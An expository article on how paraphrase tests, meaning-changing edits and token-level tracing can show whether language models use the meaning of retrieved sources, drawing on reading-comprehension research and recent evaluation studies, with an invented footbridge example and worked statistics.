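# Paraphrase tests and token-level tracing as evidence that language models integrate retrieved information

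## What does it mean for a language model to integrate retrieved information?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by making these predictions one after another. Retrieval-augmented generation adds a search step before the model answers. Software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds the best ones to the model's input. This lets an organisation have a model answer from yesterday's notices or from private files without retraining it. The retrieved text given to the model is called the source.

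A language model given a source may work from the source's meaning, copy its words, or ignore it and answer from what the model learned in training. Researchers have two main kinds of evidence for telling which happened. A paraphrase test rewords the source or the question without changing the meaning, or asks for an answer in new words, and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Token-level tracing links parts of the answer to parts of the source, either by looking for the same words in both or by estimating how much each part of the source changed the probability of the answer.

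### How a source reaches the answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("footbridge" might become "foot" and "bridge"). The source, the question and the part of the answer already written form one sequence of tokens. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one and adds it to the sequence. This process produces the whole answer, whether the model is quoting the source or reasoning from it.

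Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, and facts that recur in the training text leave traces in them. These traces are the model's parametric memory, which lets it name the capital of France without a source. Experimenters cannot switch this memory off, so they commonly ask the model the same questions with and without the source and compare the scores. The score without the source is called the no-source baseline.

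Most current language models are transformers, which move information between positions in the text through components called attention heads. A head compares the current token with earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from their positions to the current position. In a standard transformer, information from the retrieved passage can reach the answer only through these heads. A head may carry over the identity of a particular token, which is enough for copying, or something more abstract about the passage.

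### Four answers about a footbridge

Suppose a visitor to the invented town of Orsel asks a language model whether they can use the footbridge to cross the river on 6 May. The model's training text included old tourist guides to Orsel, and its search returns this sentence from the town's website: "The Orsel footbridge was closed on 4 May after an inspection found rust in its cables."

| How the answer arises | Answer |
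|---|---|
| Copying | The Orsel footbridge was closed on 4 May after an inspection found rust in its cables. |
| Rewording | The crossing shut in early May, when inspectors discovered corroded cables. |
| Parametric memory | Yes. The footbridge is open to walkers all year round. |
| Drawing a consequence | Probably not. Plan another way over the river unless the bridge has reopened since 4 May. |

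The labels in the table describe how each answer arose, which a reader could not reliably tell from the answers alone. A model that has fully worked out what the closure means for the visitor might still quote the notice, because a quotation is often the best reply. The reworded answer could come from replacing words with synonyms one at a time. "Probably not" could come from a general caution about old bridges. If the training text had included a news report of the closure, the answer from memory would have been correct and agreed with the source. A single answer is therefore poor evidence of how the model produced it. Changing the source or the question and checking how the answer changes gives stronger evidence.

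### A definition of semantic integration

Semantic integration is the use of a source's meaning, and it places three requirements on a model's answers.

- The answer survives rewording. If the notice reads "Officials shut the Orsel crossing on the fourth of May, once a check of its cables had turned up corrosion", the visitor should get the same advice.
- The answer changes when the meaning changes. If "4 May" becomes "14 May", the bridge is still open on the 6th, and the right answer flips from no to yes although the edit added a single digit. Such an alteration is a meaning-changing edit.
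- The information combines with other knowledge. The notice mentions neither visitors nor 6 May. To get from the notice to the advice, the model has to supply the facts that walkers cannot cross a closed bridge, that the 6th comes after the 4th, and that repairs to rusty cables usually take longer than two days.

Each requirement is weak evidence on its own. A model that ignores the source meets the rewording requirement, because rewording the notice cannot change its answer. A simple program that copies the date from the notice will follow the change from 4 to 14 May without any understanding of what happened on that day. A model could also give sensible advice about bridges from general knowledge. It is much harder to meet all three requirements on the same source by accident. Success can also be partial. A model may handle dates well but lose track of negations, so anyone claiming integration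 needs to specify the kind of source and the kind of question.

A paraphrase test checks only the requirement that answers stay the same after rewording. Adding edits that change the meaning also tests the requirement that answers change accordingly. Neither version tests whether the model can combine the source with what it already knows, which requires questions about the consequences of what the source says.

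Rewording is a useful test because lexical overlap, the share of words that two texts have in common, is not a reliable measure of whether they mean the same thing. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) counts two texts, from phrases up to whole documents, as paraphrases if they mean the same thing, however much their wording and grammar differ. One example pairs "Avoid procrastination" with "Stop postponing what you seek to do", which share no words. In another, removing "not" from an instruction reverses the advice but leaves nearly all the wording unchanged. A method that judges by shared words gets both cases wrong. Wahle adds that many paraphrases hold only in context. For example, "club" can stand for "nightclub" in one conversation and for a sports club in another.

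In *From Form(s) to Meaning*, Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024) base a philosophical version of the idea on Gottlob Frege's observation that "the morning star" and "the evening star" present the same planet in different ways. Someone who knows that both names refer to Venus should answer questions about it the same way under either name. They therefore treat consistent answers across wordings as necessary but not sufficient for grasping meaning. They also distinguish consistency from accuracy. In one of their illustrations, a model consistently gives the wrong answer, Marrakesh instead of Rabat, in both English and German. The model they tested, a June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, often gave inconsistent answers even about simple facts. That result is too old to describe current models, but the reasoning behind the test does not depend on it.

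### Where the idea comes from

Psychologists faced the same problem with people several decades earlier. In an experiment published in 1967, Jacqueline Sachs had 96 people listen to 24 recorded passages and judge, after each one, whether a test sentence was identical to a sentence in the passage. Some test sentences were identical, some had a different meaning, and others differed only in form, such as a switch between active and passive voice. Listeners detected all the changes well when tested immediately. After another 80 syllables of the passage, less than half a minute of speech, they detected changes in form only slightly better than chance but still caught most changes in meaning. Sachs concluded that people hold the original wording only as long as they need it to understand the sentence, and then store the meaning. A listener to the Orsel notice would soon be unable to tell whether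 it had mentioned the rust before or after the closure, but would still object to a version in which the inspectors found rust in the handrail.

If comprehension leaves a memory of meaning, a test that rewards memory of wording doesn't measure comprehension. The educational psychologist Richard Anderson took up this point in *How to Construct Achievement Tests to Assess Comprehension* (1972), complaining that educational researchers had no clear and consistent definition of what their tests measured. A pupil who remembers only the sound of a sentence can answer a question that repeats it with one word left out. A question in new words prevents this, because the pupil can connect it to the lesson only through their shared meaning. Royer and Cunningham (1978), in *On the Theory and Measurement of Reading Comprehension*, cite both Anderson and Sachs for the view that comprehension keeps the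 meaning of a message but not its form. They contrast this with a person who memorises a phrase in a foreign language without understanding it.

Anderson and Biddle (1975), in *On asking people questions about what they are reading*, report that people scored higher on verbatim questions than on paraphrased ones in every experiment where the questions came right after reading. Over the following week, scores fell more on the verbatim questions than on the paraphrased ones. Anderson and Biddle thought the most likely explanation was that people have at least two memory codes, a short-lived one close to the surface of the text and a more lasting one based on meaning. But the verbatim advantage does not always fade within a week. In two experiments with 662 high school students, *Retention of Text Information as a Function of the Nature, Timing, and Number of Quizzes* found much higher scores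 on verbatim questions both in the first quiz and in a test a week later.

In *A Sentence Verification Technique for Measuring Reading Comprehension*, Royer, Hastings and Hook (1979) built a test that already used both rewording and meaning-changing edits. Children read a twelve-sentence passage, then marked sixteen test sentences "old" if they matched or meant the same as a sentence in the passage, and "new" otherwise. For the original "One drift was piled against the garage door", the paraphrase was "One mound blocked the entrance to the garage", and the changed version put the drift against the cellar door. A fourth type, the distractor, fitted the theme but matched no sentence in the passage. Fifth graders reading text at their own level correctly classified 89% of the originals, 90% of the distractors and 73% of the changed sentences, but only 54% of the paraphrases, where guessing would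 give about 50%. The test sentences themselves may explain some of that gap. A drift can lie against a door without blocking the entrance, so a child could reasonably answer "new" to the paraphrase. Royer and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the sentences by intuition.

Royer and colleagues also described two hypothetical poor readers. The first reads word by word. This reader recognises the originals and rejects the distractors, but wrongly rejects paraphrases because their words are new and wrongly accepts changed sentences because nearly all their words are familiar. The second relies on general knowledge and pays little attention to the text, so accepts the paraphrases but also accepts the changed sentences without noticing the change. These readers resemble the two ways a language model can fail to integrate a source, which are matching on words and answering from parametric memory.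 The patterns were hypotheses, and a year earlier Royer and Cunningham had instead predicted that a reader who relied too much on high-level expectations would reject the changed sentences, because they often violate the gist of the passage.

In their 1983 book *Strategies of Discourse Comprehension*, Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch separated three levels at which a reader can represent a text. The surface form is the exact words and syntax. The textbase is the set of propositions that the text expresses, meaning its single ideas stripped of their wording. The situation model is the reader's picture of the state of affairs that the text describes, filled out with knowledge from elsewhere. Kintsch had earlier devised a notation for propositions, which Royer and Cunningham describe, with the predicate first and numbers standing for propositions nested inside others. In that style the Orsel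 notice comes out roughly as follows:

1. (CLOSE, FOOTBRIDGE)
2. (ORSEL, FOOTBRIDGE)
3. (ON, 1, 4 MAY)
4. (FIND, INSPECTION, RUST)
5. (IN, RUST, CABLES)
6. (PART OF, CABLES, FOOTBRIDGE)
7. (AFTER, 1, 4)

A good paraphrase changes the surface form but keeps all seven propositions. Changing the date from 4 May to 14 May alters only proposition 3. The advice to the visitor is not in the list, because it belongs to the situation model, in which the closed bridge is on somebody's route. Kintsch, Welsch and colleagues (1990) later used hypotheses of this kind about how memory represents text in *Sentence Memory* to explain how readers recognise sentences from a passage.

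Royer and Cunningham treat outside knowledge as central to comprehension. Readers who are told that John went to a seafood restaurant, ordered lobster and paid assume that he ate lobster, though this is never stated. Royer and Cunningham still recommended that tests meant to track gains in reading leave out questions that require a deliberate search of prior knowledge. A child who has never been camping may read a story perfectly well and still fail to guess what the father in it used to cut firewood. The same caution applies to models, since a wrong answer about what follows from a source may reflect missing background knowledge rather than a failure to use the source.

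### Where the comparison with human readers is uncertain

Sachs's listeners had lost the original wording by the time of the later tests, so they must have relied on something else to spot changes of meaning. A model answering from a retrieved source still has every token of that source in its sequence, and its attention heads can access them as it writes, as in an open-book exam. Royer and Cunningham observed that when people can look back at a text freely, it is hard to write sensible questions about it that don't require inference. Rewording makes looking back less useful to a model that searches for matching words, but the model still has the original text, unlike a person who remembers only the meaning.

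Prior knowledge was already a serious problem in reading tests, and it is a larger one in tests of language models. Royer and Cunningham report that seventeen secretaries and staff members took a reading test of about fifth-grade level without seeing its passages and averaged 33 correct out of 45. A model's parametric memory covers far more than any such group knows, which is one reason to test with invented or very recent facts and to measure how well the model answers without the source.

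It is also unclear whether a model has anything that corresponds to a textbase or a situation model. A model is trained on enormous numbers of paraphrases, and it might connect "rust" with "corrosion" through learned word associations without representing a bridge that nobody can cross. Ohmer and colleagues describe a continuing dispute about whether a system trained mainly on text can acquire meaning at all. The requirements for semantic integration do not settle that dispute, because they concern how answers change when the source changes, and a model could meet them through internal processes quite unlike a human reader's.

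## How is a paraphrase test built and scored?

To answer a question from a source, a model has to find the relevant part of the source and turn it into an answer. Shared words can help with both steps. Whether the test changes the source, the question or the required answer determines which step loses that help.

Suppose the question is "When was the Orsel footbridge closed?" and the source is the town's notice, "The Orsel footbridge was closed on 4 May after an inspection found rust in its cables." A simple program could answer by finding the question's words in the notice and copying the date beside them. Each test design makes a different step of this method harder.

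| What changes | Example | Link that loses shared words |
|---|---|---|
| Source | "Officials shut the Orsel crossing on the fourth of May, once a check of its cables had turned up corrosion." | Question to source, and source to answer if the tester expects the original wording |
| Question | "On what date did the bridge for walkers in Orsel shut?" | Question to source |
| Answer | "Tell a neighbour what happened, without using the notice's words for the bridge, the closure or the rust." | Source to answer |

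When the tester rewords the source or the question, the model can still copy a date from the source. A correct answer shows that the model connected "shut" with "closed", but not that it could restate the notice. When the tester asks for an answer in new words, the question can repeat the notice's wording. The model may then find the right sentence by matching words, but it has to do the rewording itself. A model that knows many synonyms but copies its answers would pass the test if only the source or question were reworded, and fail if it had to reword the answer.

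Rewording the question also leaves the source in the same wording the model may have seen in training. If the system runs a live search, the reworded question may retrieve different documents, so the tester has to keep the source fixed to learn anything about the model.

Ohmer and colleagues measured how much it matters which part of a prompt is reworded. They gave GPT-3.5 prompts made of an instruction and some sentences to judge. When the model judged whether two sentences mean the same thing, its answers stayed the same 89.5% of the time if only the instruction was reworded and 78.4% if only the sentences were. When it judged whether one sentence follows from another, rewording the instruction had the larger effect, with answers staying the same 64.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the sentences.

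*When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (2025) describes a test that requires answers in new words, though each source is only one sentence. The researchers gave models sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", which readers can misread as saying that the man hunted the deer, and asked them to split each one in two. They scored separately whether the model split the sentence and whether it understood it. Any test of this design needs both scores, because a model can reword the source fluently but get the facts wrong, or understand the source but still quote it.

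### Choosing facts and writing paraphrases

A paraphrase test first needs facts that aren't stored in the model's weights, and invented ones are the safest choice. NeoQA, a 2025 test set by Max Glockner and colleagues, uses generated news events. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead used real Wikipedia passages and dropped the questions that the model answered correctly without the passage.

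A paraphrase test needs rules for what a paraphrase may change. For the mathematics problems in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), the researchers told a model to paraphrase each problem while keeping every number and formula, asking for the same quantity, and adding or removing no condition, entity or unit. A program then compared the numbers in the two versions and requested a new paraphrase if they differed. On the Orsel notice, this check would catch a slip from "4 May" to "14 May". But it would also reject the correct paraphrase "the fourth of May" and accept "opened" in place of "closed".

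The result depends partly on whether people or models write the paraphrases. Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, collected 7,782 paraphrases from people and 7,295 from models. The human paraphrases differed more from the originals in wording and grammar. On three of their four datasets, the models they tested were more consistent on the machine-written paraphrases. A test that uses only machine-written paraphrases may therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

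The tester also has to decide whether the model under test may write its own paraphrases. Ohmer and colleagues had the model write its own, reasoning that a model should treat two texts alike if it produced one as a rewording of the other. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) uses one model to reword the questions and another to answer them. The choice probably affects scores slightly. When Ohmer and colleagues replaced the model's own translations with reference translations, its consistency fell in six of seven cases, by up to 5.2 percentage points.

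One paraphrase per question is too few, because any single rewording may happen to be easy or awkward. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, wrote five paraphrases of each question in six multiple-choice benchmarks and gave them to 34 models, most of them from 2024. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of questions across the original wording and the five paraphrases, and this share rose with each paraphrase added.

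### Measuring how much the wording changed

A paraphrase that keeps most of the original words tests very little, so the tester measures the remaining lexical overlap. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, average three measures:

- the number of different words that the two texts share, divided by the number of different words in either text;
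- the share of the original's three-word runs that reappear in the paraphrase;
- the share of its five-character runs that reappear, which also picks up related forms such as "inspect" and "inspection".

The Orsel notice and the reworded version in the table contain 28 different words between them and share 6 ("the", "Orsel", "on", "May", "its" and "cables"), which gives 0.21 on the word measure. None of the notice's 14 three-word runs appears in the reworded version. Changing only "4 May" to "14 May" in the original notice gives 15 shared words out of 17, or 0.88, and keeps 11 of the 14 runs. By these measures, the notice with the wrong date is much closer to the original than the faithful paraphrase is.

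A tester therefore also has to report how well the paraphrase preserves meaning, and Wahle argues for recording exactly which edits turned one text into the other. *Rent-a-RAG* (2026), which rewrites a whole collection of documents for retrieval, reports a median word overlap with the originals of about 0.26, while the originals still supported 82% of the sentences in the rewritten documents. Numeric precision was 0.953, so by that measure roughly one number in twenty was wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for a general search collection, but it would make a test about dates unreliable.

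A paraphrase test needs to measure the word overlap between the question and the source separately, because rewording a source can accidentally bring it closer to the question. The benchmark NoLiMa uses question-source pairs that share almost no words.

### Checking that the meaning survived

People can compare the two versions directly. In the work of Srikanth and colleagues, one author judged every paraphrase, and three other people judged a sample of 100. Agreement among the four, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they were judging whether a paraphrase preserved the correct answer to a reasoning problem, which is a looser standard than whether it kept the same meaning. They accepted "The man saved 10% with a coupon" as a paraphrase of "The man got a discount". In a retrieved source, that change would be a fault because it adds a coupon and a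 percentage that the model could be asked about.

Another human check is to show people only the paraphrase and have them answer the test question. This catches paraphrases that have lost the answer, though it may miss changes elsewhere in the text.

A model can act as the judge at much lower cost. Srikanth and colleagues tried models trained to decide whether one text follows from another, but found them too strict for their purpose. In *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023) had GPT-3.5 pick out the test items that a person could still answer but a model could not, and 69% of its picks were right. Current models should do better. A tester still needs to compare the judge with human raters on a sample, and it helps to use a different model from the one under test, which would have the same blind spots as a judge.

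Checking equivalence with embeddings takes even less effort. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The check can miss a change in meaning, since the notices dated 4 May and 14 May would probably get nearly identical lists. It can also reject usable passages. Wu and colleagues used embeddings to compare edited Wikipedia passages with earlier versions, and people's accuracy in answering questions from the passages did not consistently fall as the similarity fell. A tester who threw out every passage with low similarity would lose many that people could still answer from.

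Ertan and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that translates a model's internal activity into a long list of features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject or idea. For each passage, they compute how closely the original's features match the paraphrase's, then average the results. They generate three candidate paraphrases and keep the one with the highest feature similarity minus word overlap. The score separated paraphrases that kept names, numbers and dates from ones that had lost them, but its absolute values varied with the model that supplied the features, so no fixed threshold will suit every case. One wrong date in a long document can also have little effect on the average. For the Orsel notice, having a person check that the date is still 4 May is better than relying on any similarity score.

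### Adding edits that change the answer

The test also needs meaning-changing edits, to catch a model that ignores the source. In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) used 300 pairs of texts for each of six kinds of edit to test a search agent built on a small language model. The answer should stay the same after a paraphrase or an irrelevant addition, but change when a fact is deleted or when a relation, a value or the scope of a statement is changed. The agent responded correctly to 92.21% of the paraphrases but only 69.36% of the meaning-changing edits on average.

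In one of their cases, the evidence is that Mara Lin founded the Cedar Museum and was born in Bellhaven, and the question is where the museum's founder was born. After they deleted the sentence about her birth, a comparison agent still answered "Bellhaven", while theirs replied that the evidence did not give a birthplace. Their agent was weaker on scope, at 62.25%. When told that not all of six sensors had passed a test, it concluded that some had, although the statement would also be true if none had.

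The size of an edit also matters, because any edit can change a model's answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed 14.9% of a model's answers, while rewording one sentence changed 14.1%. They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that alters a similar share of the tokens, because they found that larger paraphrases changed more answers. For a one-digit edit to the Orsel notice, the matching paraphrase would replace a single word.

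The last two runs are the no-source baseline and a repeat of the original prompt. The repeat shows how often answers vary by chance, since software often picks tokens partly at random, but it can't replace the matched paraphrase. In another experiment by Yang and colleagues, 14 of 24 comparisons showed effects larger than this random variation, but 12 of those 14 effects disappeared when the team used paraphrases as the comparison.

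### Scoring a test of 200 questions

The simplest scores need only a record of which questions the model got right in each condition.

- **Retention** is the share of questions answered correctly with the original source that the model still answers correctly with the paraphrase. It measures invariance, meaning stability under rewording.
- **Agreement** is the share of all questions on which the model is right both times or wrong both times. It also measures invariance.
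- **Sensitivity to meaning** is the share of questions on which the model gives the new correct answer after a meaning-changing edit.

In a hypothetical test of 200 questions, a model gets 180 right with the original source and 162 right with a paraphrase. It gets 24 questions right only with the original and 6 right only with the paraphrase.

| | Right with paraphrase | Wrong with paraphrase | Total |
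|---|---|---|---|
| Right with original | 156 | 24 | 180 |
| Wrong with original | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

Accuracy falls from 90% to 81%. Retention is 156 out of 180, or 86.7%, and agreement is 170 out of 200, or 85%. The net loss is 18 questions, but the rewording changed the result on 30, which the two accuracies alone would not show. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports a more extreme real case. When the researchers scored a small model on Spanish science questions using several wordings of each answer option, 126 questions went from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong, so accuracy moved by only 0.1 points.

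McNemar's test checks whether a loss like this could easily be chance. It uses only the questions whose result changed. If rewording made no difference on average, each of the 30 would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, like the toss of a fair coin. The usual approximation is

(lost − gained)² ÷ (lost + gained) = (24 − 6)² ÷ 30 = 10.8

which corresponds to a probability of about 0.001. Counting the coin tosses exactly gives 0.0014 for a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 in either direction. If the tester forgot that the same questions appeared twice and compared 180 out of 200 with 162 out of 200 as if they came from separate tests, the probability would be about 0.011, which makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

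Someone who runs many comparisons needs a stricter cutoff. *PARSE* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents that read retrieved documents, applies the exact test to seven comparisons and so lowers the usual cutoff of 0.05 to 0.0071. The invented result would still pass at this lower cutoff.

A small probability doesn't measure the size of the effect, so the tester should also report an interval for it. Here the loss is 9 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 14. Intervals matter even more when a test finds no effect. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), models read records of an AI agent's work and pick the step where it went wrong. The researchers reworded the reasoning at the faulty step in 285 records, and Claude Sonnet 5 got 168 right, compared with 167 before the rewording. The interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 3.5, so a large dependence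 on wording is unlikely, but the test could have missed a small one. As a control, they also reworded the step before the faulty one, and the model got 166 right.

The invented model gets 60 questions right with no source. The original source therefore adds 120 correct answers and the paraphrase adds 102, which is 85% of the original gain. The 60 may also inflate the retention score. If the model gets all of them right in every condition, the 24 losses all fall on the 120 questions where it needed the source, and retention on those is 96 out of 120, or 80%. Depending on the question format, the 60 correct answers may not reflect parametric memory. With four answer options, guessing alone would produce about 50.

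After the meaning-changing edit, the model gives the new correct answer on 120 of the 200 questions, a sensitivity of 60%. The other 80 answers need to be sorted, by hand or by program, into repeats of the old answer and new wrong answers. If most are repeats, the model was not using the changed text, and some of its stability under paraphrase probably came from not using the source either. A new wrong answer means that the edit affected the output but the model processed it incorrectly.

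The tester should also count how many questions the model gets right in all three versions (original, paraphrased and edited). Based on the totals alone, that count could be anywhere from 76 to 120, or 38% to 60% of the test, which is well below the 81% that the paraphrase score suggests on its own.

Counting right and wrong answers misses smaller shifts, such as a fall in the probability of the correct answer from 0.95 to 0.85. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) defines graded scores for models that rate how well a caption fits an image, and a tester could apply the same idea to the probability of an answer. The paper's invariance error is the average absolute change in the rating after a paraphrase, where zero is ideal. Its sensitivity is the average drop in the rating when the caption is changed to a false one. The paper also reports how often the true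 caption rates higher than the false one, with 50% expected by chance.

### Consistency across many wordings

With several paraphrases per question, comparing pairs of conditions becomes awkward. Srikanth and colleagues define paraphrastic consistency, or PC, as the probability that a model is either right on both or wrong on both of two wordings of the same problem. They put all the wordings of a problem into a bucket and write θ for the share of that bucket the model gets right. Their estimate, averaged over buckets, is

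PC = average of θ² + (1 − θ)²

Suppose two models each score 80% with five wordings per problem. The first gets every wording right on 80% of the problems and every wording wrong on the rest. None of its errors depend on phrasing, so its PC is 1. The second gets four of the five wordings right on every problem. All of its errors depend on phrasing, and its PC is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest possible at 80% accuracy.

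The estimate is too high when a bucket has few wordings, because the formula in effect draws two at random and can draw the same one twice. In the 200-question test, each bucket has two wordings. The formula gives 1 for the 170 questions with matching results and 0.5 for the other 30, an average of 0.925, although plain agreement is 0.85. With eight wordings and the same underlying agreement, the formula would give about 0.87. Srikanth and colleagues used an average of 7.3 to 8.4 paraphrases per problem, so the effect on their results should be small.

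They applied the measure to 1,000 everyday reasoning problems, none of which involved retrieval. The most accurate model, a 2019 version of RoBERTa that they trained for the task, reached a PC of about 0.9. PC needs to be reported alongside accuracy, because a model that always picks option A is perfectly consistent. Lunardi and colleagues found a similar pattern among models with up to 15 billion parameters, where the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate (a correlation of −0.51). Among larger models, consistency and accuracy rose together (0.79).

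### Two early tests

In a 2023 study, Wu and colleagues paraphrased the passages of SQuAD 1.1, a set of questions about Wikipedia text in which each answer is a phrase from the passage. They translated every passage into another language and back, repeating this for twelve languages, and kept the paraphrases that still contained the accepted answers. The drop in their main model's score, for RoBERTa-large, ranged from 1.57% with Spanish to 20.13% with Hindi.

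They then built a harder set from questions that RoBERTa-large got wrong because of the paraphrase. People checked 247 of these failures and found that a person could answer only 53 of the questions from the paraphrase. A wider selection by GPT-3.5 produced 158 questions on 150 passages. Five other models lost between 41.5% and 50.2% of their scores on this set.

The paper's headline drop of more than 41% therefore shows that questions chosen because one model failed them were also hard for similar models, not how much paraphrasing usually lowers a model's performance. The selection method was right 69% of the time, so many of the questions may also have been faulty, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they might be underestimating the models.

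Their own example shows how hard it is to get a clean paraphrase. The original passage says that a president of Harvard died a year after 1803, in 1804. The back-translated version attaches "1804" to the dispute over his successor, so the reader can no longer look up the year of death and has to infer it by adding a year to 1803. RoBERTa-large answered 1803, and a person answered 1804.

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, the same researchers (Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro, 2025) later replaced passages with newer versions from Wikipedia's edit history. Models of the same generation lost at most 3.06%. Those edits include factual updates and vandalism as well as rewording, so the two results are not directly comparable. But the location of the edit mattered. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the sampled cases where the models still answered correctly,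 and in only 34.5% of the cases where at least one model answered incorrectly. A tester should record whether each paraphrase changed that sentence.

Multisense consistency, which Ohmer and colleagues introduced in 2024, compares a model's answers with each other instead of with an answer key. They had GPT-3.5 answer a set of questions, reword or translate them, and answer again. The score is the share of questions on which the two answers count as the same. It is stricter than PC, which treats two different wrong answers as agreement. In the 200-question test, the 14 questions that the model got wrong both times could lower the score from 85% to as little as 78%.

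They also asked the original questions twice, to measure random variation. On questions about Olympic downhill medallists, GPT-3.5 gave the same answer 88.9% of the time when the wording stayed the same and 61.5% when it changed. Random variation can't account for most of that gap. For example, GPT-3.5 named Brigitte Oertli as the women's bronze medallist in 1988 when asked the original question, but Karin Dedler when asked the paraphrase. The medallist questions came without a source, so the results show that the model's recall from parametric memory depended on the wording of the question. They don't show how it would have read a page of results.

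## How does token-level tracing work, and what does it miss?

A paraphrase test measures a model's behaviour over many questions, while token-level tracing starts from a single answer. Token matching finds tokens that appear in both the source and the answer, so it needs only those two texts. Influence attribution estimates how much the source affects the probability of the answer, which requires access to the model.

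Matching misses most reworded use of a source and picks up words that the source and the answer share by coincidence. Influence attribution can detect reworded use, but a source can also influence an answer that misstates it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which finds the text that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports it. If a model misreads a document, the document contributed to the mistake but doesn't support it.

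### Searching for shared text

The simplest matching method finds every run of tokens that appears in both texts and keeps the longest ones. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this for the OLMo models, whose developers publish all of their training data. The system links an answer to training data rather than to a retrieved source, but the matching would work the same way for either. One OLMo model's training data contains 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents. The system works in five steps.

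1. It finds the maximal matching spans, which are runs of tokens that occur verbatim in the training data and aren't part of a longer run that does. A span can't begin or end inside a word or continue past the end of a sentence.
2. It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each span and keeps the spans with the lowest products, which tend to be long or to contain rare words. It keeps about one span for every 20 tokens of the answer.
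3. It retrieves up to ten passages that contain each span.
4. It merges overlapping spans, and passages from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a search-engine score that counts shared words and gives rare ones more weight.

The search is fast because the software has already sorted every position in the training data alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match starting at a given word of the answer, it looks up where the answer's text from that word onward would fall in the sorted list and checks the neighbouring entries. In a test on 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the first three steps took 4.46 seconds per answer.

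Liu and colleagues warn that a match between an answer and a document doesn't show that the document caused the answer or supports it. A match is stronger evidence when it is less likely to arise by chance. The copied answer about the Orsel footbridge shares a run of 16 words with the town's notice, including a place name and a date. Such a match would be very unlikely unless the model had copied the notice or seen the same sentence in training. The reworded answer, "The crossing shut in early May, when inspectors discovered corroded cables", shares no run longer than one word with the notice.

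The wrong answer from memory, "Yes. The footbridge is open to walkers all year round", also has only one word in its longest match with the notice. That word, "footbridge", was in the visitor's question too, so the model could have produced it without the notice. Matching therefore can't distinguish a correct answer based on the notice from a wrong one that ignores it. A tester can reduce such coincidental matches by excluding words from the question, but that leaves even less of the reworded answer to match.

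Much lighter rewording also breaks exact matching. In *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code fragments after replacing some of the recurring names with random strings. OLMoTrace had to find the program each fragment came from among 100,000. They scored it by mean reciprocal rank, which is 100% if the right program always comes first and 50% if it always comes second.

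| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Gurioli and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1% | 10.5% |
| 60 tokens | 44.3% | 89.6% |
| 480 tokens | 67.3% | 99.3% |

Each changed name splits a long match into shorter ones, and short runs of code appear in many programs. OLMoTrace did better on the shortest fragments because they rarely contained a changed name. The other method first searches by embedding, then compares the sets of short character sequences in two programs, so one changed name has little effect on the comparison. But renaming leaves the order and structure of the code intact, while a paraphrase of the Orsel notice would change order and structure as well as words.

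Plagiarism checkers have a similar weakness. Wahle ran two of them on text that automatic tools had paraphrased. In some tests, the average reported match was 1% for text from the tool SpinBot and 3% for text from SpinnerChief. Turnitin reported a much higher average for SpinBot text, 31%. In most cases, the checkers still identified the right source.

### Searching for similar text

A tracing program can also look for similar text instead of identical text. *LMLineage* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents without access to the model. For each sentence of the answer, it searches every input document for the best-fitting window, a continuous stretch of words. To score a window, it finds the window's most similar word for each word of the sentence, averages these similarities, and multiplies the average by the square root of the window's length. It then computes embeddings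 for the sentence and for each document's best window, and links the sentence to the document whose window has the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

Hou and colleagues tested token-level tracing on answers to ten questions in Chinese, each with three real web pages. A person working with a language model labelled each of the 71 sentences in the answers as coming mainly from the user's request, the web pages or the answering model itself.

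Scores for shared wording were near zero, at about 0.05 for a measure based on edit distance (the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another) and about 0.03 for one based on BM25. Nearly all the sentences fell below the published cut-offs of about 0.51 for plagiarism and 0.80 for near-duplicates. By embedding similarity, the best window was closer to the sentence than the whole document was for 84.5% of the sentences. Even the windows were usually not very close, with an average similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.02 for whole documents.

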